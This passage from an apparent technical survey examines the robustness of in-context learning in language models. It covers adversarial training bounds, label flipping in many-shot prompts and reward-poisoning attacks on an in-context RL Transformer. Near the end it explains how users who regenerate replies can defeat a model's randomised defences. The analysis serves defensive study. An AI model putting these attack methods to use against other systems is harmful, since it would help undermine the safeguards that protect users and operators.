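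Suppose one feature has an average signal of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has an average signal of 0.1 and a variance of 0.01. The best ordinary classifier weights each feature by its signal divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 10. It relies mostly on the second feature, even though a small shift can reverse that feature's signal. The best robust classifier adds a constant to each variance before dividing. If the constant is 1, the weights become 0.5 and about 0.1, so it relies mostly on the first feature.

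Kumano proves that a sufficiently deep model with adversarial training comes within order $1/\sqrt T + 1/N$ of the lowest possible error under attack, even on unseen tasks. Standard training generally leaves a gap that no amount of data removes. The theorem covers only a family of tasks with normally distributed inputs, but image experiments with ordinary attention showed the same pattern. On Caltech-256 images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 78.0% to 74.6%.

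In a many-shot prompt, however, the user writes the examples themselves. Kumano's theorem assumes that they are clean, so it offers no protection there.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, let the adversary change which tasks the model meets. They also study linear attention, on tasks where the model must infer a linear relationship from $N$ examples with $d$ input features. The adversary may move the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to $\rho$. The model's worst-case error is then at most

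$$\text{ordinary error} + C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N} + O\!\left(\frac1N\right),$$

where $m$ is the width of each attention unit. With the first penalty held fixed, the tolerable shift grows like $\sqrt m$, so a model four times as wide can withstand twice the shift. Zhang and colleagues also find that the number of extra examples needed to offset a shift grows like $\rho^2$. In their simulations, a shift of $\rho = 1$ cost about 1,195 extra examples at a width of 16 and 675 at a width of 256.

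These extra examples help because they describe the new task accurately. This setting is a poor match for one where a user chooses examples to mislead the model. A wider model that learns better from accurate examples may also learn better from misleading ones.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to that case when they flipped some of the labels in prompts for 21 real models. They recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which a model's accuracy stayed above 70%. With eight examples, this share was 44% for the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model and 59% for one six times its size. But in a task with two labels, flipping half of the examples' labels at random leaves no information about which label is which. A model that still does well then must be relying on what it already knew, so the test partly measures how much models ignore their examples. Zhang and colleagues present it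 only as qualitative support.

### Corrupted rewards in the prompt

In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) let the adversary falsify the data the model learns from. Their learner is a small Transformer that reads its past actions and rewards and picks the next action. Its weights stay fixed while it plays, so the adversary can influence it only through this record, whereas poisoning a training set changes the weights.

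The learner trains alongside a population of attackers. Each attacker alters rewards to make the learner do badly and is penalised if its changes exceed a budget, while the learner practises using the altered record to find the action that is best under the true rewards. In the main test, the learner chose among five actions for 500 rounds, and the attacker could alter the reward in 40% of rounds. The table gives average regret on the true rewards, which would be about 167 if the learner chose at random. A fixed attacker always alters a given action's reward by the same amount, while an adaptive one responds to what has happened so far.

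| Learner | No attack | Fixed attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against fixed attackers | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Trained against adaptive attackers | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |
| Same Transformer, no adversarial training | 12.1 | 61.6 | 97.9 |
| Thompson sampling | 9.1 | 106.3 | 90.2 |
| Robust bandit algorithm that discards extreme rewards | 15.8 | 88.4 | 85.1 |

Learners trained against the right kind of attacker had far lower regret than the standard algorithms, including one designed for corrupted rewards. The learner trained only against fixed attackers did no better than those algorithms once the attacker could adapt. Training against adaptive attackers greatly reduced regret under attack but raised it when there was no attack.

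The bounds for learners with corrupted feedback hold for every attack of a given size. Sasnauskas and colleagues have no such guarantee, and they leave open whether their training converges to a stable solution. In the main fixed-attacker tests, they paired each learner with an attacker trained against a different copy of the learner, so that it wouldn't face an attack it had already seen. An opponent with a learner's exact weights could train an attack against that copy. The method also needs someone to supply the best action during training, which is easy in a simulated game but hard for a general-purpose assistant.

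### Starting the conversation again

Randomisation protects a learner only if the adversary has to act before seeing the random outcome. A language model can randomise by sampling its words, but many chat services let the user ask for another reply or start again, so the user can see each result before deciding whether to keep it.

Suppose the forecaster flips a fair coin to choose between 45% and 55%. An adversary who has settled on the outcome 1 wants the lower forecast, so he discards any round that gives 55% and asks again until he gets 45%, which takes two tries on average. In every round he keeps, the forecast errs in the direction he wants, just as if he had seen the coin before choosing the outcome. The guarantee still holds on average over all the rounds, including the discarded ones, but he can count only the rounds he keeps.

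A bound on the average reply also does little to limit how bad the worst of a hundred can be. If a model gives an unwanted answer 1% of the time and each draw is independent, 100 draws have a 63% chance of including at least one.

Restarting also erases the record of past losses that a no-regret learner uses to improve. A model that begins each conversation afresh returns to the same prior and update rule every time. The user remembers which prompts worked, so over many conversations only the user learns, and can test prompts on the model to predict how it will respond to them later.

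A developer could restore some of the protection by treating all of a user's attempts as one long game and keeping a record across restarts. The system would then have to recognise the same user under different accounts. If the model learned from that record, the user would also gain a lasting way to influence it.
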